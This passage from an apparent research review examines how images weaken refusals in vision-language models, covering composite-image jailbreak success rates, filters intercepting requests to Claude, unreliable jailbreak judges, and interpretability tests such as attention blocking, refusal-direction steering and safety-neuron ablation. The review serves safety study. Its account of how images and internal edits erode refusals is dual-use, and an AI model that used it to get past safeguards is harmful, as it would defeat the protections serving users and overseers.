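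Chen and colleagues varied the number of distinct pictures while keeping the canvas, the file size and the panels of text fixed. The nine distractor panels held crops of one picture, three pictures used three times each, or nine different pictures. On Gemma 3 4B, the ASR was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%, respectively. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it was 18.5%, 20.8% and 22.0%, a rise that chance could easily explain (p = 0.25). These results count against a large effect on either model, but they don't refute the result on GPT-4o, which this test didn't include. They also don't show whether the number of panels matters, because every version had twelve.

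Tests with noise images provide stronger evidence against a general rule about complexity. On GPT-4o, Yang and colleagues found that adding nine noise panels raised the ASR only from 18.8% to 20.0%, far less than adding nine photographs did. Chen and colleagues found the reverse on Gemma 3 4B, where the ASR was 73% with noise panels and 41% with photographs. It was 55% with blurred photographs, 58% with flat colours and 61% with scrambled photographs. Attacks on this model therefore succeeded more often when the distractors had less recognisable content. An experimenter who used only noise as the control would conclude that ordinary photographs protect Gemma 3 4B from the attack.

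Visual density is also a poor basis for a filter. Chen and colleagues set a threshold on compressed file size that caught 80% of attack panels, but it also flagged 67% of harmless ones. Filtering on pixel entropy did no better than chance.

The way the pictures were built had a larger effect than swapping the scenes. Gemma 3 4B had an ASR of 60% with the original CS-DJ pictures and 41% when Chen and colleagues rebuilt them with photographs from the same pool. The original method placed each photograph on a white background, while theirs resized it to fill a square panel. White pixels made up 84% of the original pictures and 33% of the rebuilt ones. Chen and colleagues link the 19-point difference in ASR to the white padding, but the two methods also resized the photographs differently, so the padding may not be the whole cause.

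On the other four models, the two constructions differed by no more than about 5 points. The padding problem may therefore be specific to Gemma 3 4B, but an experimenter can't know in advance whether a given model has it. A blind baseline should use the same layout, borders and image-processing software as the attack, so that the effects of these details aren't mistaken for an effect of the picture's subject.

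### Two tests without the request

Chen and colleagues withdrew two earlier tests of the number of panels. In both, the panels containing the written request came last in the sequence, so they appeared only in the twelve-panel version. The first test had looked like strong support for the complexity explanation, because the ASR on GPT-4o rose from 0.3% to 4.8% and then 30.7% as the picture grew from one panel to four and then twelve. The second test kept the total canvas size constant, and its rates on Gemma 3 4B were 2.9%, 6.1% and 45.7%.

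Neither test shows whether extra panels weaken refusals. But if the accompanying text stayed the same, as in the other tests, the smaller versions serve as an accidental control in which the model receives the attack's instructions and a picture but not the written request. The low rates on GPT-4o mean that the instructions and scenes were not enough without the written request. This is expected of an attack that puts the request only in the picture, and it doesn't show whether typing the request would work as well.

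The first test gave higher rates on Gemma 3 4B, where a single panel without the written request reached 16.0%. The panel showed a scene generated for the request, so the model may have guessed the subject from it. Judges can also mark an answer as harmful when it addresses a related question instead of the original. Reading a sample of these answers would show which explanation is right.

### Requests that never reached Claude

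The ASR of zero that Chen and colleagues recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with noise panels came from Anthropic's interface, which intercepted all 313 requests. The researchers' software recorded each interception as "I'm sorry", so in the results they looked like refusals by Claude. The logs revealed that the interface had also intercepted many requests in another condition:

| Distractor panels | Intercepted | ASR, all requests | ASR, requests that got through |
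|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 0.0% | – |
| Unrelated photographs | 4.2% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Matching scenes | 41.5% | 22.0% | 37.7% |
| Swapped scenes | 1.0% | 25.9% | 26.1% |

Across all requests, swapping the scenes raises the ASR by about 4 points. Among the requests that got through the interface, it lowers the ASR by almost 12 points, nearly the same drop as on Qwen3-VL-8B. The two drops may not be comparable, because the requests that got through are a selected group. The interface may have stopped the most openly harmful requests, which Claude would probably have refused anyway.

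These data establish little about how swapping the scene affects Claude itself, because Claude might have refused all the intercepted requests or helped with all of them. Its ASR could be anywhere from 22.0% to 63.5% with matching scenes and from 25.9% to 26.9% with swapped scenes. The swap could therefore have raised Claude's ASR by as much as 5 points or lowered it by as much as 38.

The cause of the interceptions is also unknown. The matching and swapped conditions used the same scenes in different pairings, so the scenes alone can't explain why the rate fell from 41.5% to 1.0%. A filter might have reacted to the combination of scene and request, or the service might have changed between the runs. Chen and colleagues did not check the MML results for interception, so a filter may also partly explain Claude's ASR of 2% on that attack.

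Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that counting a filter's refusals together with the model's can be misleading. They put their own filters in front of VLMs, and each filter replied with a fixed message, so they could tell its refusals from the model's. When 100 harmful requests were displayed as images, InternVL3-8B and a filter that reads images refused all 100, and the filter made 99 of those refusals. With a filter that reads only text, the total was 91, and the model made all of them.

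One of the text-only filters blocked all 100 requests when they were typed and none when the same words appeared in an image. Any comparison between typed and displayed requests on a commercial service could therefore measure a gap in the filter, even if the model treats both forms alike. That gap is still a weakness of the service, but more refusal training on images would not be the obvious fix. Researchers can avoid this confusion by testing open models without a filter. For commercial services, they should report the share of requests the filter blocked in every condition, including the blind baseline.

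### Judges and small effects

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as their main judge and rescored some responses with another model trained for the task. They compared the two judges on Gemma 3 4B's responses to FigStep pictures that showed the request alone or with three added panels of plain colours, photographs or related scenes. The judges' ASRs differed by about 2, 8, 18 and 10 points in these four conditions. A constant gap would cancel out when one condition's ASR is subtracted from another's. Because the gap varied, some of the apparent effect of the added panels could come from the choice of judge.

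Chen and colleagues take about 10 points as the typical disagreement, and for effects near that size they rely on the direction more than on the exact numbers. The 11.9-point effect of swapping scenes is only slightly larger. Under the second judge, the ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B also fell, from 32.3% to 11.5%, or 20.8 points. Matching scenes raise the ASR under both judges, but one estimate of the effect is nearly twice the other.

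A human annotator labelled 250 of the FigStep responses and agreed with the main judge on 80% of them. Extrapolating these labels to the full conditions would raise the ASR by 7.2 points for the request alone and lower it by 3.4 points for the version with photographs. The effect of adding the photographs would shrink from about 34 points to 24, which is still large, but a 10-point error could erase most of the other differences in the study. The human labels did not cover the swapped scenes, so the one effect that passed the attribution rule depends entirely on automatic judges.

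Judges can disagree much more than this. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 596 responses, and three general-purpose language models recognised between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If a judge makes the same kinds of error in both conditions, the formula for measured ASR gives

measured difference = (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) × true difference

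A judge that misses most successful jailbreaks can hide an image effect, even if it has no false positives. If the true effect is 12 points, a judge that recognises 65% of harmful answers would measure 7.8 points, and one that recognises 6% would measure 0.7. When the judge's error rates differ between conditions, the condition with the lower true success rate can even score higher. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

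Variation between runs can produce false effects of a similar size. In a single run on Gemma 3 4B, shrinking the displayed request to a quarter of the canvas appeared to raise the ASR by 7 points (p = 0.003). Averaged over three runs per request, the increase was 1.2 points (p = 0.36). The 19-point gap between the two CS-DJ constructions also comes from single runs, but the confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap.

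## Measurements inside the model

Comparing refusal rates with and without an image can show that the image matters, but not how it changes the answer. To find out how, researchers with access to a model's weights record or alter its internal activity. A transformer processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it has a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state. A mechanism called attention passes information between the hidden states of different tokens. In the models Zhang and colleagues tested, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones.

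If hidden states differ between refused and answered requests, the difference might cause the refusal or merely accompany it. An intervention can distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter keeps the prompt the same, changes something inside the model and checks whether the answer changes.

### An image placed after the request

Placing the image after the request provides one test without any intervention. The hidden states of the request tokens are then the same with and without the image at every layer. Any effect of the image must come from later positions, which are the image tokens, the formatting tokens that close the user's turn, and the answer.

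Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a blank image in 22 settings. The image came after the request in 19 of them, and the refusal threshold clearly shifted in 14 of those 19. The image can therefore change the decision without changing how the model processed the request.

### Blocking attention to the image

To test whether the later positions pick up the effect by reading the image, Zhang and colleagues blocked every position after the image from attending to its tokens. The image stayed in the prompt, so the length and order were unchanged. The table gives the refusal rates:

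| Model and requests | No image | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
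| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

The block undid the whole shift on MiMo-VL and part of it on Qwen3-VL-8B and both versions of LLaVA. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it mostly affected requests that the model had refused only with the image. The model answered 27 of those 37 requests, but just 3 of the 45 that it had refused with or without the image. Zhang and colleagues do not count the change on Kimi-VL, because McNemar's test gave p = 0.078 on only 100 requests.

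The MiMo-VL result also suggests that a longer prompt doesn't lower refusals unless later positions can attend to the added tokens. Filler text had lowered this model's refusals about as much as the image did, so length alone was a possible cause. But when attention to the image is blocked, the prompt is just as long and refusals do not fall. The test doesn't show that the added tokens have to be visual, because blocking attention to the filler might restore refusals too.

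*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that blocking attention shows what happens when a path is missing, not whether the model normally uses it. The block also shifts attention to the remaining tokens, which could have side effects. With attention blocked, MiMo-VL's refusal rate on harmless requests was 10 points higher than without an image. Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether this came from the block or from the image tokens shifting the positions of later tokens.

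The two LLaVA versions receive the image before the request, so the block also changes how they process the request. Their results therefore don't show that the effect occurs at the final decision.

### Adding and removing the image's effect

Zhang and colleagues also changed the hidden state directly, on Qwen3-VL-8B. They calculated the average change that a blank image made to the hidden state of the last input token, halfway through the model's layers. They then added this change to requests without an image and subtracted it from requests with one. As a control, they used a random direction of the same size. These are the numbers refused out of 100 harmless requests:

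| Condition | No change | Image's change | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image, change added | 44 | 65 | 39 |
| Blank image, change subtracted | 81 | 64 | 79 |

The random direction is a control, like the random pixel changes in tests of optimised images. Its small effects show that an arbitrary disturbance of this size is not enough to change refusals much. The image itself raised refusals by 37. Adding its average change at just one position in one layer raised them by 21, about half of the image's effect, and subtracting it lowered them by 17.

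The evidence from other models is less direct. Earlier research on text models found a direction in the last token's hidden state that separates refused requests from answered ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the image moved this refusal signal, then predicted the change in refusals from how the signal related to refusals in prompts without images. The signal accounted for 56% of the rise in refusals on Qwen3-VL-8B and 81% of the fall on the Clean LLaVA. It barely moved on Kimi-VL or the Mixed LLaVA, although their refusals rose by 19 and 15 points. On MiMo-VL, the predicted fall was 50.8 points, which is impossible because the model refused only about 44% of these requests to begin with. At least on that model, the relation between signal and refusals evidently changes when an image is present.

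Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the addition and removal test on one model and only on harmless requests. They also make no claim about whether an image changes a model's judgement of harm.

They adapted the test from *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026), which tried removal on harmful requests. Yin and colleagues selected prompts that each model refused without an image, then added jailbreak images. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate fell to 15.9%. Subtracting the image direction, which is the average change caused by harmless images, raised it to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. The image direction clearly outperformed the random one in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer.

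Harmless and jailbreak images moved the hidden state in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every combination, where 1 means an identical direction. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the jailbreak images moved it further. The presence and content effects may therefore share a mechanism, with the content changing how far the hidden state moves. But the directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were almost unrelated, and neither restored refusals on the other model.

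The size of the recovery depends heavily on how refusals are scored. Yin and colleagues counted answers that began with stock refusal phrases, and by this measure removal raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 points. When a language model classified the answers instead, 81 to 95% already counted as refusals before any intervention, and removal raised the rate by an average of 8 points. Much of the 41-point gain may therefore be a return to standard refusal wording.

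### Searching for safety neurons

Li and colleagues looked for individual neurons that drive refusal in ten VLMs. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's activity, and each model has about a million candidates. The search had three steps:

- They trained simple classifiers to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones it answered, which narrowed the candidates to about 2,000.
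- They set individual candidates to their average value on harmless requests and measured how much less likely the answer was to open with a refusal. To be confirmed, a neuron needed a clearly larger effect than a set of 300 control neurons.
- They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and searched again, for up to three rounds, because backup neurons can take over when others stop working.

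For text, the search found 48 to 130 neurons per model, 88 on average, or less than 0.01% of the total. Ablating these neurons by holding them at their average values on harmless inputs reduced refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 points on requests like those used in the search. On the bare requests in ViSafe-Eval, averaged over all image conditions, refusals fell by 43 points, ranging from 8 on Qwen3.5-9B to 87 on Qwen3-VL-2B. General ability hardly changed in the models where Li and colleagues measured it, so the ablation did not simply break those models.

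On some models, the ablation mostly removed stock phrases such as an opening apology, and the judge still labelled most responses as refusals. On Qwen3.5-9B, the drop in refusals measured by the judge's labels was only 9% of the drop measured by phrase matching. The ablated neurons in that model seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse.

Li and colleagues repeated the search with harmful and safe images, all paired with the same neutral question. They found at most nine neurons per model, and none in two models. Ablating these neurons lowered refusals on images like those in the search by a median of 17 points, but had no consistent effect on ViSafe-Eval. They conclude that visual safety is diffuse, though not necessarily absent, meaning that it doesn't depend on a few individual neurons.

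### Why missing visual neurons do not rule out an image effect

Li and colleagues' own results suggest that an image can affect refusal through the neurons found with text. When the question was neutral and only the image was harmful, ablating these neurons still reduced refusals by an average of 20 points. The neurons seem to belong to a shared refusal mechanism that the researchers happened to find using text.

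The search was also unsuited to finding a presence effect because it compared harmful images with safe ones, so every input contained an image. A neuron that responded equally to any image, including a blank one, would look the same in both groups and be excluded at the first step. Li and colleagues also did not examine attention patterns, the route that Zhang and colleagues blocked.

An effect can be spread over many neurons and still follow a simple pattern. Li and colleagues tested for such a pattern by removing directions, each of which can involve thousands of neurons, from the hidden state. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the best visual direction reduced refusals of harmful images by 30 points, and removing fifty reduced them by 53. Removing random directions also reduced refusals, by 5 points for one and 25 for fifty, so the effect specific to the visual directions is 25 points for one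 and 28 for fifty. Li and colleagues interpret the growth from 30 to 53 points as evidence that visual safety needs at least fifty directions, but a single direction could account for most of the specific effect on this model, the only one with a random control.

### The jailbreak-related shift

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied requests whose text was openly harmful. They averaged the last token's hidden state over prompts that the model refused and over prompts that jailbroke it. The jailbreak direction d is a vector of length 1 that points from the first average to the second. If h(I, T) is the hidden state with image I and text T, and h(T) is the hidden state with the text alone, then

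jailbreak-related shift = [h(I, T) − h(T)] · d

A larger value means that the image moved the hidden state further towards those of successful jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues found larger shifts for jailbreaks than for refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other VLMs, and almost no shift for harmless requests. Some of this pattern is expected because d is defined to point towards jailbreaks. However, they calculated d from the HADES dataset, and the pattern also appeared on another dataset.

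They then varied the images on LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one test, they covered harmful pictures with different amounts of noise, and the shift and the ASR both rose as more of the picture was left visible. In the other, the HADES comparison described earlier, both rose as the picture matched the text more closely. Because the text was fixed, these tests show that the picture affects both the hidden state and the ASR. The link between the shift and the jailbreaks is only correlational, since both could depend on something else in the picture.

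In a further experiment on the same model, removing the jailbreak-related shift lowered the ASR on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%, and removing half of it lowered the ASR to 46.2%. Using a random direction instead left the ASR at 84.2%. Wei and colleagues also tested the opposite, pushing the hidden states of refused prompts along d. Between 67.7% and 80.1% of these prompts became jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

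This is good evidence that d influences refusal on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the removal may do more than cancel the image's effect. An earlier study of the HADES instructions, described in the section on blank images, measured an ASR of 26.1% for LLaVA-1.5 with no image. The 12.4% measured after the removal is less than half that rate, though the comparison is rough because the judges differed. If the removal makes the model stricter than it was without an image, the fall in ASR overstates how much the shift contributed.

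### Where the accounts agree and differ

Zhang, Li, Wei and their colleagues all trace refusal to the language model, which processes text and images together. Their results are consistent with an image changing the activity of a refusal mechanism that also handles text. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, reports similar evidence from four VLMs. The boundary between refused and answered text prompts also worked for prompts with images, but most harmful prompts with images fell on the answered side. Pushing hidden states across the boundary made the models refuse even harmless prompts.

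The accounts differ on which part of the image matters. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank image is enough to change refusals, in either direction depending on the model. Wei and colleagues emphasise content. They also measured the shift on harmless requests, but did not report whether an image changes how often the model refuses them. Azulay and colleagues found some correlational evidence that content matters. On Qwen3-VL-32B, the refusal signal was moderate for harmful images but much weaker when a harmless object replaced the dangerous one. An image's presence and its content could easily both affect the same model.

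Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the model still recognises the harm. Zou and colleagues argue that it often doesn't. They trained classifiers on hidden states to separate safe from unsafe prompts, and accuracy was about 90% for text but only about 65% when an image carried part of the meaning. Wei and colleagues reply that the harm in such prompts may be hard to infer from the picture. With openly harmful text, their classifiers separated harmless prompts, refusals and jailbreaks almost perfectly, and many jailbroken answers contained warnings. They conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

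Neither kind of evidence for recognition is conclusive. The harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so a classifier could have used differences in topic or style. The list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is essential to", which could appear in almost any set of instructions.

A better test would measure recognition and refusal separately. Research on text models has found a harmfulness signal at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the whole input. An experimenter could place a blank image or an attack image before a harmful request and record both signals. If Zou and colleagues are right, the harmfulness signal should weaken. If Wei and colleagues are right, it should stay strong while the refusal signal weakens. On MiMo-VL, a blank image after the request lowered refusals without changing the request's hidden states, so refusals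 can fall without a weaker harmfulness signal at the end of the request. The model could still represent the request as less harmful at later positions.

Another experiment could connect the neuron study to the blank-image results. The experimenter would add a blank image to the prompt and hold the text safety neurons at the values they have without an image. If refusals returned to the rate without an image, the image would be acting through those neurons, and if the shift remained, the image would have to be acting through some other mechanism.
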